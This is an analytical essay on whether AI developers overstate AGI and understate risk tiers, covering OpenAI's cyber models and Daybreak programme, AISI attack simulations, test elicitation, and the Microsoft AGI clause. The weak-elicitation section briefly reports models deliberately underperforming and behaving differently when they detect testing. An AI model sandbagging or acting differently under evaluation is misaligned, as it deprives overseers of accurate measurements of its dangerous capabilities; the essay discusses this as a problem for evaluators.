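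The other reason is that steady progress can look sudden when a test requires many steps in a row to succeed. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each of 32 steps in an attack, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is *p* to the 32nd power. With *p* at 90%, the model finishes about 3% of the time, so ten attempts would most likely produce no success at all. Raising *p* by about six percentage points, to 96.3%, lets it finish 30% of the time. In real attacks, steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the same kind of effect applies. The change matters outside the test too, because an attacker also cares about finishing.

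Marcus's point therefore counts against the conclusion that Mythos showed a large advance in AI generally. It doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the model's cyber skill, which was the stated reason for restricting it.

A better objection is that another model soon matched Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's full attack simulations, which AISI took to mean that the gains were not limited to one model family. AISI later counted both models, which it dated to April, among the largest jumps it had observed. Sceptics argue, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This only somewhat weakens the case for keeping Mythos from the public, because OpenAI had safeguards against cyber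 misuse and serious attacks may take months to come to light. The capability was real, but the need for such a tight restriction is open to dispute, so if Anthropic did exaggerate, it was most likely about the restriction.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI answered Anthropic's Mythos within about a week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. It promised verified defenders broader access than Anthropic, which had limited Mythos to a small group of companies, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity*. OpenAI's programme for these customers, Daybreak, became a product line over the following months. In June OpenAI began letting security vendors build its models into products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Business Standard's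 *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists IBM, PwC, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners.

Safeguards created part of the demand. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI then divided Daybreak into two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the system that screens cybersecurity requests to the general models, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model at the time, completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

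GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol, the model it was built on, largely in which requests it will carry out. It beat Sol on some tests of skill, but Sol did better at finding flaws and writing reports about them, and at one hard exploit-building task under the standard limit on turns. Much of what Daybreak Red customers get is therefore permission to do things OpenAI blocks for ordinary customers. A cynic could say that OpenAI blocks a capability so that it can sell it to approved customers. But OpenAI has to verify those customers' identities, monitor their use and obtain legal attestations from them, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have blocked less.

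OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High and explicitly below Critical. If a Critical rating were an easy way to sell a security product, this would have been an obvious place to use one. The label was already in the news, because days earlier the company had said that the unreleased Astra might reach Critical.

The sequel, GPT-6 Cyber, did get a Critical rating when OpenAI released it to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classified as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security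 Flaws* (2026).

Prices offer a rough way to separate the value of the rating from the value of access. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a software directory listing and not the strongest source, gives a price of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes.) About ten days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office work such as entering invoices, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra is also rated Critical in cybersecurity but costs $1 and $5, as reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

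Terra is a cheap model, so the twentyfold gap exaggerates the premium. Astra is a fairer comparison. OpenAI says Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, which puts Astra at about $10 and $50. GPT-6 Cyber would then cost twice as much as Astra, a general model with the same Critical rating, so the rating can't explain the higher price. Customers are presumably paying for the specialized training and for a model that won't refuse their work.

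| Model | Cyber rating | Who could use it at launch | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Approved Daybreak Red customers | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Critical | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users; developers | $1 / $5 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Selected Daybreak Red customers | $20 / $100 |

A higher danger rating doesn't necessarily mean tighter access either. OpenAI restricted access to a model rated High but put one rated Critical on general sale, because access depends on which safeguards are switched on as well as on what the model can do.

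The public figures for Daybreak cover its size and costs but not its revenue. According to press reports collected in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, "thousands" of security professionals take part, and OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support those who protect critical infrastructure. The reports also put the cost of the Linux bug hunt at $1.2 million and include complaints from researchers that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

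Outsiders have mostly confirmed that the capability exists. Dragos, an industrial security firm working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing protective equipment. The evidence is stronger for the general model, GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security laboratory that also worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol.

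In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. That fits OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical and Sol only High. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra is much more capable than Sol, but less direct evidence that Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns real-world systems.

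### When a high tier pays for itself

A high danger rating is an expensive form of publicity if it restricts sales. OpenAI delayed Astra, held back training runs and warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It could have had many of the same headlines for less, because a developer can publish a striking demonstration, such as the one from a $1.2 million bug hunt, without putting its model in a higher tier. To show that danger ratings sell, critics need to identify customers or investors who were attracted by the tier itself and would not have been persuaded by the test results.

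The payoff formula for the two ratings can accommodate this if we add a term D(t) for the business that a risk tier attracts. A developer then gains by assigning a tier *t* above the tier t* that the evidence supports when

D(t) − D(t*) > C(t) − C(t*)

A developer gains from a high danger rating only if the extra demand is worth more than the extra cost of safeguards and delay. (For simplicity, this assumes that nobody punishes a developer for rating a model too high.) If the rating attracts some business but not enough to cover that cost, the developer still prefers a low rating, though less strongly. The rival view would then be right that a high rating attracts business, but wrong that developers have a net incentive to give one.

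The invented developer from the earlier example brings in $7 billion a year from its model, and a higher tier means an eight-week delay. To make up the lost revenue within the year, the tier would have to raise sales by 8/44, or about 18%, over the remaining 44 weeks. If half of the delayed sales arrive later anyway, the required increase is about 9%. A label is unlikely to raise sales that much, although it might for a small developer that sells mainly to security firms.

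Both sides of the inequality change over time. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra when it released Terra, so a second Critical model should cost less to protect than the first. But the label becomes less impressive when an inexpensive model for processing invoices has it too. The first model in a tier probably brings the most publicity and the highest costs.

Cybersecurity is where a high danger rating is most likely to earn a developer more than it costs, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A bank that wants to test its own network will pay for a model that can break into it, and the developer can verify the bank's identity. The overlap is smaller in biology, because few legitimate customers want help creating a known threat. Drug researchers want related skills, but a high rating brings filters that may block their harmless requests. In AI self-improvement,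 the most obvious user is the developer itself, which can use the capability internally without selling it, though the rating might still impress investors.

A high rating in cybersecurity is therefore less persuasive on its own than a high rating in biology. In the earlier invented example, a high rating raised an outsider's confidence from 30% to 84%. If demand from security firms raised the share of undeserving models that get the high tier from 5% to 30%, the same rating would raise that confidence only to 46%. Cybersecurity is also the area where outsiders can test whether a model can break into a simulated network, without relying on the developer's word.

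## The case that the ratings differ because they measure different things

The suspicion and its first rival both attribute a developer's ratings to self-interest. A third view is that even an honest developer's two ratings would often differ, because they measure different things. An AGI scale measures how well a model does across many kinds of work, while a risk tier depends on whether the model would materially help someone cause one kind of severe harm. A model can therefore be high on either and low on the other.

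### Breadth and peak ability

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* scale rates a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. A system that matches the median skilled adult on most tasks is Competent, even if it is superhuman at a few. Morris and colleagues (2023) thought ChatGPT already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they rated it Emerging, a lower level, because it had not reached Competent on most tasks.

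Later scales also reward breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems on a scale where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. It gives ten abilities equal weight, so excellence in one adds at most ten points. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile instead of a single score. They would test a system on ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the human median on even one faculty would have "significant cognitive weaknesses".

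A risk tier works more like a maximum, in that weakness at other tasks doesn't lower it. Several of OpenAI's thresholds list alternatives, any one of which is enough to reach the tier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performance as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count the objects in an image. Miscounting objects is a gap in general intelligence, but it wouldn't protect a network that the same system could break into.

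Risk tiers also leave out some of the largest possible effects of a general system. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be severe, plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Morris and colleagues expect an Expert AGI to displace many workers. Job losses spread over a decade would fit those criteria poorly, so a model could in principle transform the labour market without entering any risk tier.

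Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, argue that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI on any definition. They add that this is why developers' safety policies respond to specific dangers rather than to general intelligence. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with researchers directing and checking it, but the wording of the policies supports the point.)

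### Two constructed profiles

A hypothetical AI office assistant performs at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on 93 of 100 cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though a person has to direct each step. The other seven tasks matter most for the risk tiers, and include exploiting software, troubleshooting virology experiments and engineering AI research. The assistant is no better than a beginner at these.

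A hypothetical AI model might be an expert only in exploiting software. Without human help, it could find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and build working attacks on them better than any person can. But it couldn't plan a meeting, follow a novel or learn a trade.

Suppose also that the assistant scores 90% on each of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, while the specialist scores 100% on two and 10% on the other eight. Their totals are 90% and 28%.

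| Scale | Broad assistant | Exploit specialist |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Competent AGI | Superhuman but narrow, so not AGI |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 90% | 28% |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not AGI: needs direction | Not AGI: does one kind of work |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Below High | Critical |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Below High | Below High |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High |

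The specialist's score of 28% is close to that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that scored 27% on the same scale, according to Sarma and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 57%. A developer could truthfully announce "Competent AGI, no High risks" for the assistant and "nowhere near AGI, Critical risk" for the specialist.

Real models are less extreme than either profile. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, its security model, on a general one, and writing exploits draws on reasoning and planning that are also useful for many other tasks. Developers rely on this overlap in their testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, describes how developers commonly check whether a new model scores below an older one they already consider safe. The tests can include general benchmarks of mathematics, science and problem-solving, because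 these correlate strongly with performance in specialized fields. A developer that judges its weaker models safe this way can't also maintain that general ability has little to do with danger. However, the Forum warns that the inference becomes less reliable near a threshold, and that a model may improve in a narrow, risky field while its general scores barely move.

The explanation that the ratings measure different things also works better for the specialist than for the assistant. The assistant stays out of the High tier only because its seven weak tasks happen to be the dangerous ones. If it did well on 98 of the 100 tasks, it could be weak on only two, so it would have to match skilled adults on at least five of the seven dangerous ones. That could be enough for a High rating, since OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of a good mid-career research engineer.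 Low risk tiers are therefore easy to reconcile with a modest AGI claim but much harder to reconcile with a claim that a model outperforms people at nearly everything, which is the combination that critics of the developers worry about.

### The burden of proof

Proving that a model is AGI should be difficult. Morris and colleagues observe that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at some level. They would tolerate a few failures, but the system would have to pass a very high share of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding.

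Developers usually need only one impressive result to boast about a model in public. No standard benchmark for AGI exists, so they can choose which result to show. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, notes that even for Google DeepMind's AGI levels, the choice of benchmark, certification and later revision remain tied to the company.

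Caution can be a good reason for a risk tier to require less proof. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may err on the side of testing too many models in depth, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. The same reasoning supports precautionary ratings. For example, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra weeks before it concluded that the model belonged there, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

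To see how far this can move a rating, let *p* be the probability that a model meets a threshold, given all the evidence. Wrongly assigning the tier costs society K in needless safeguards and delay, and wrongly withholding it costs L in expected harm. An honest developer that cares about both should assign the tier when pL > (1 − p)K, which is the same as

p > K / (K + L)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a developer should assign a model to the high risk tier once the probability that it meets the tier's standard exceeds 10%. A careful speaker might consider wrongly claiming AGI and wrongly withholding the claim equally bad, and so wait until the probability of AGI exceeds 50%. If the evidence gives a model a 30% chance of meeting each standard, an honest developer assigns the high risk tier and doesn't claim AGI.

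An honest developer will therefore rate some models too high on risk. Of the models it places in the tier at a 30% chance of meeting the threshold, seven in ten will not meet it. This is the intended result of the precaution, though a critic who discovers it later might suspect the developer of advertising its models as dangerous.

The burden of proof raises honest risk ratings relative to honest AGI ratings, so it can't explain why a developer would rate its own model high on AGI and low on risk. An innocent explanation of that pattern has to rely on the difference in breadth or on the limits of testing.

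### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, by finding better prompts, giving it tools, allowing it more computing time or training it further for the task. Passing a test proves that a model can do the task, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't find a way to draw the ability out. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) conclude that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's potential risks.

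Suppose a model solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks with ordinary prompts and would solve 65% with the best available methods, and its developer treats a score of 60% as High capability. If the developer tries only ordinary prompts, it will rate the model too low. A developer acting in good faith could make this mistake even after adding ten points as a safety margin, because its estimate would be 55%, still below the threshold.

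Tests can miss abilities that a model has. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test it could have passed, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions with fewer restrictions. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities covered only the version with safeguards, whereas OpenAI had tested o1 both with and without them. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. OpenAI's framework calls for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, or a conservative upper bound on them, when the model deliberately underperforms.

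A correct rating can also go out of date. Users often discover better prompts and tools in the months after a release, and the Forum notes that a model that fails a test now might pass it later with better tools. Attackers can combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, but developers typically test each model alone.

Weak elicitation also lowers scores on AGI benchmarks, but developers have a commercial reason to fix it there, for instance with a custom setup like the one that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on what its developer has built around it. If a developer spent months on the setup for an AGI benchmark and ran its danger tests with default settings, the two ratings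 would differ because of unequal effort. That would be shading through the choice of tests, even if unintentional. Outsiders could look for it by comparing the tools, computing time and extra training behind each set of results.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about the record, although they overlap in places.

| Evidence | Developers shade AGI up and risk down | Danger ratings sell | The scales measure different things |
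|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of AGI claims | Shortly before funding rounds | Shortly before funding rounds, along with warnings of danger | After strong test results, whatever the funding calendar |
| Danger scores near a threshold | Bunched just below it | Bunched just above it, mainly where the tier attracts customers | No bunching, and developers rate close cases up |
| Thresholds rewritten as models approach | Mostly made harder to reach | Left alone or made easier to reach | Changed in both directions as knowledge improves |
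| Outside scores against the developer's own | Outsiders find more danger and less generality | Outsiders find less danger and less generality | Differences in both directions, which shrink when the test setups match |
| The same ability on both scales | Higher on the AGI scale | High on both | Equal, or higher on the risk scale through precaution |

The timing of AGI claims barely helps to show whether developers' ratings differ because of self-interest or because they measure different things. A better model tends to bring strong test results, a product launch and investor interest within the same few months, so even an honest claim will often come close to a funding round. A claim made just before a funding round, with no new model or result to support it, would be stronger evidence of self-interest.

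Bunching just below a threshold would be better evidence, because weak elicitation lowers scores everywhere and wouldn't concentrate them there. But few models score close enough to a threshold to test for bunching. If a score near the threshold is equally likely to fall on either side, five out of five would fall below it by chance about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Even that overstates the evidence, because successive models from one company resemble each other and a developer runs many tests, some of which will look suspicious by chance.

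A rewritten threshold is consistent with all three views until someone checks whether it was loosened or tightened. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework came as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Because the policy dated largely from 2023, an honest company would revise it, as would one that wanted to escape it. Applying the old and new thresholds to the same model would show whether its tier changes.

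Outside evaluators' scores can show whether a developer understates or exaggerates a model's danger. They are less useful for telling deliberate understatement from honest error, because an outsider who tries harder to elicit dangerous capabilities will find more danger in either case. The comparison is fair only if both sides run the same test with similar effort. It should also use the developer's scores rather than its risk tier. A developer may assign a tier as a precaution, so an outsider's result can fall short of that tier without contradicting the developer's measurements.

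### Whether "different things" can excuse any gap

Critics can object that this explanation gives no reason to trust the ratings, because it fits every possible result. A developer can always say afterwards that one scale covers something the other leaves out. If a broadly capable model gets a low risk tier, the developer can say that dangerous skills are exceptions to its broad ability. If outsiders later find those skills, the developer can say that its tests didn't do enough to elicit them.

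A company that claims AGI and reports low risk tiers could be required to list in advance the tasks its model still fails, and outsiders could test the model on them. As in Desai's study of corporate profits, only the part of the gap that these failures don't explain would count against the company.

The argument that the ratings measure different things fails where both scales rate the same ability. Breadth can't explain a gap in the ratings of a single skill, and neither can weak elicitation if both ratings rest on the same tests. The burden of proof should, if anything, make the risk rating higher. In the earlier example, a developer that waits until a model is 50% likely to have a skill before claiming it should have assigned the matching risk tier at 10%.

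AI research is the clearest example of an ability that appears on both scales, but the two ratings conflict only if the standards are equally demanding. A model might be good enough at research to support a claim of AGI and still be far from fully automating AI research, which is OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. A rating below Critical would therefore be consistent with the claim. A rating below High would be harder to defend, because that threshold is much closer to the work of an ordinary skilled engineer.

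## What a developer gains or loses by calling a model AGI

For most developers, the reward for claiming AGI depends on how investors, recruits and customers react. OpenAI's reward was more definite, because for almost seven years its agreements with Microsoft attached consequences to the term. The companies' announcements, and press reports on the parts they kept private, show roughly what declaring AGI would have been worth to each company.

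### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would pay for computing by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says the arrangement would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI said more narrowly that the licences covered only pre-AGI technology. On either reading, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it could keep its most valuable system or sell it to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft stood to lose access to what it had been paying for. Microsoft's funding rounds came to more than $13 billion by 2023, according to Quartz (2026), which also reported trial testimony that Microsoft had collected roughly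 $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship.

The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract worth this much, and the companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report by The Information that a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion. The wording Willison quotes requires only the "ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI might have used a forecast to argue that it had met the test. But the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test therefore protected Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. It was a poor measure of general intelligence, since a narrow system with a large enough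 market could also earn $100 billion.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so it no longer risked losing the technology itself. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue sharing, and access to confidential research methods, though that access was due to expire by 2030 anyway.

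Under these terms, declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI about $4.8 billion a year in payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* puts that revenue at $2 billion a month in March 2026. Microsoft's net loss would have been smaller, about $3.5 billion a year, because it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when the companies signed the October terms and so had a claim on that share of the money OpenAI kept. Both figures are upper limits, because Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of some revenue, and those payments might have stopped too.

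OpenAI (2026) announced the end of this arrangement on 27 April 2026, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to a total cap, whether or not anyone declared AGI. The announcement described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

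| Terms in force | Who would decide | What a declaration of AGI would have changed | Who would have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI | OpenAI, at Microsoft's expense |
| 2023 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, subject to the reported profit test | The same, but only once $100 billion in profits was within reach | OpenAI, with Microsoft's return protected |
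| October 2025 to April 2026 | An expert panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | Revenue sharing and exclusivity would end | OpenAI, but Microsoft would keep the models |
| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing that either company has announced | Neither |

The April amendment is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected. The company's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. At that rate, the 20% share comes to $8 billion a year, or about $35 billion from September 2026 to the end of 2030. If OpenAI had expected a panel to verify AGI by September, it would have wanted a great deal in return for giving up the chance to stop paying that share.

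The trade is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's leaders were planning to declare AGI for money, since they gave up the most direct way to profit from a declaration. But it doesn't prove that they thought AGI was far off. OpenAI may have received a lot in return, because the size of the cap is secret and the freedom to use other clouds was valuable. It may also have doubted that a panel would confirm a declaration, particularly if the profit test still applied. The two companies said in February that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

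### What Brockman claimed in September

Greg Brockman hedged more at the Astra briefing than "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). His firmest statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

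OpenAI made no formal AGI claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard noted, but some of the press attributed the claim to the company. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI says the model likely marks the onset of AGI. OpenAI got much of the publicity of a corporate announcement without publishing anything it would have to defend. OpenAI may have planned this, or Brockman may have just said what he thought.

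OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been less enthusiastic. Days earlier, he had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times, and in August 2025 he had told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term". If OpenAI had been coordinating a campaign around the word, it would presumably have kept him from disparaging it that week. But Siegler observes that Altman, like Brockman, suggested people would look back on the launch as the moment AGI arrived. Siegler thinks OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term because it had nothing to lose by doing so, although he also calls the claim flippant and expects it to worsen a growing public backlash against AI.

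Greg Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived brought no new legal duties. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American government review Brockman cited is voluntary and is not clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

### The missing test of economic work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, tests models on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, so it is closer to the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI than any set of puzzles or mathematics problems. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or the system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also gave the absence of one of OpenAI's own economic-work benchmarks as one reason to doubt how much Astra proves about AGI.

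A low score would be one reason to leave the test out. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model's rank also depends on its competitors, so Astra could have ranked lower without doing the work any worse than Sol.

OpenAI did publish other results on practical work, and some were far from perfect. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows, up from 13.3% for Sol, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. If OpenAI were hiding every unflattering number, it would have left these out too. But these scores are weak support for a claim of AGI, because they can't show that Astra outperforms people unless people attempt the same tasks. Even an excellent GDPval result would also have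 been little evidence that Astra is "highly autonomous" over weeks or months of work, because GDPval scores tasks that a model completes in one go.

The omission is therefore a reason to doubt that Astra meets the Charter's definition, but it doesn't show that OpenAI concealed a bad result. OpenAI could easily answer the question by publishing Astra's GDPval score alongside Sol's.

Live Science also reports that OpenAI revised several figures after the launch. The company cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0%, then restored the original number. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the changing figures to rerunning tests with small adjustments to get the best possible score. That would be shading, although OpenAI returned to the worse number in this case.

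### What 129 days can show

Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause. Tech Trenches notes the interval but concedes that the dates don't establish a motive. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, and the company would presumably have launched it at about the same time under either version of the contract, so any claim made at the launch would have come about four months after the amendment, whatever the reason for the claim.

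The contract probably still affected what executives felt free to say. Before April, a senior executive who announced AGI would have invited questions about whether OpenAI was invoking the clause, and under the October terms a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. Brockman's answer at the briefing shows that he had the change in mind. The amendment lowered the expected penalty for overclaiming (*pF* in the payoff formula), because no expert panel would check the claim, but it also removed the contractual part of the gain. OpenAI did not declare AGI while the clause was in force, when doing so would have been most valuable.

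Earlier denials fit this account. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, he argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's executives told staff that it was not. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said that the model still lacked something important, such as the ability to keep learning after release. In both cases OpenAI rated its model below AGI when a higher rating could have caused trouble with Microsoft, its largest investor. Both ratings were also reasonable, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI was being honest or doing what was convenient.

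Removing the clause wasn't enough by itself to prompt a claim of AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the amendment and before Astra, apparently without a similar claim. Most plausibly, the amendment made it easier to talk loosely about AGI, and a much stronger model then gave Brockman an occasion to do so. Showing that the contract influenced his opinion of Astra would take more evidence, such as internal messages about when to use the term.

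### Whether the word moved money

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It later sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, then scaled back its plans, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg first reported the higher target in late September, about three weeks after Brockman's claim. By 6 November, OpenAI had closed the first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine later put the round at $15 billion.

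The valuation rose by about 47% between March and November, but revenue rose faster. In March, OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and investors paid about 35.5 times that. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is equivalent to $40 billion a year, and the November valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 31 times that, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue in November than in March.

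Even the valuation OpenAI wanted can be explained without an AGI premium. At the March multiple of 35.5, $40 billion of revenue gives a valuation of about $1.42 trillion, close to the $1.4 trillion it reportedly sought. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, a Reuters report, puts the original target at $1.5 trillion, slightly above what that multiple gives. There may still have been a premium, because investors often pay a lower multiple as a company grows, and the market for AI companies fell that autumn. Without the AGI claim, the valuation might have been even lower.

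The same fall in the market affected Anthropic, which allows a crude comparison. Bloomberg reported that prospective buyers had lowered their valuation of Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, a drop of 13% to 20%. OpenAI's fell by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Reuters' figures give drops of about 25% for Anthropic and 17% for OpenAI. OpenAI's valuation held up a little better in both accounts, which is consistent with an AGI premium. But the OpenAI figures compare an asking price with a completed sale, whereas the Anthropic figures come from conversations about a listing that had not happened. The two companies also differ in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the gap to a remark at a press briefing.

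Amazon's investment in OpenAI might have been a better test. Amazon agreed in February to invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion later. The second part depended on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. If so, a contract would again have tied money to the term. GeekWire examined the filings and found that one event would force Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days, but the companies had redacted the definition of that event. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the event was not AGI, but Altman's statement doesn't rule that out, because a deal can pay out at AGI without stopping there.

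Amazon had paid in full by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026), so Brockman's public claim five weeks later can't have triggered the payments. Amazon did not explain why it paid. It could buy the shares at any time, and it bought $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after June. The hidden milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the staggered payments suggest that it made at least the first by choice.

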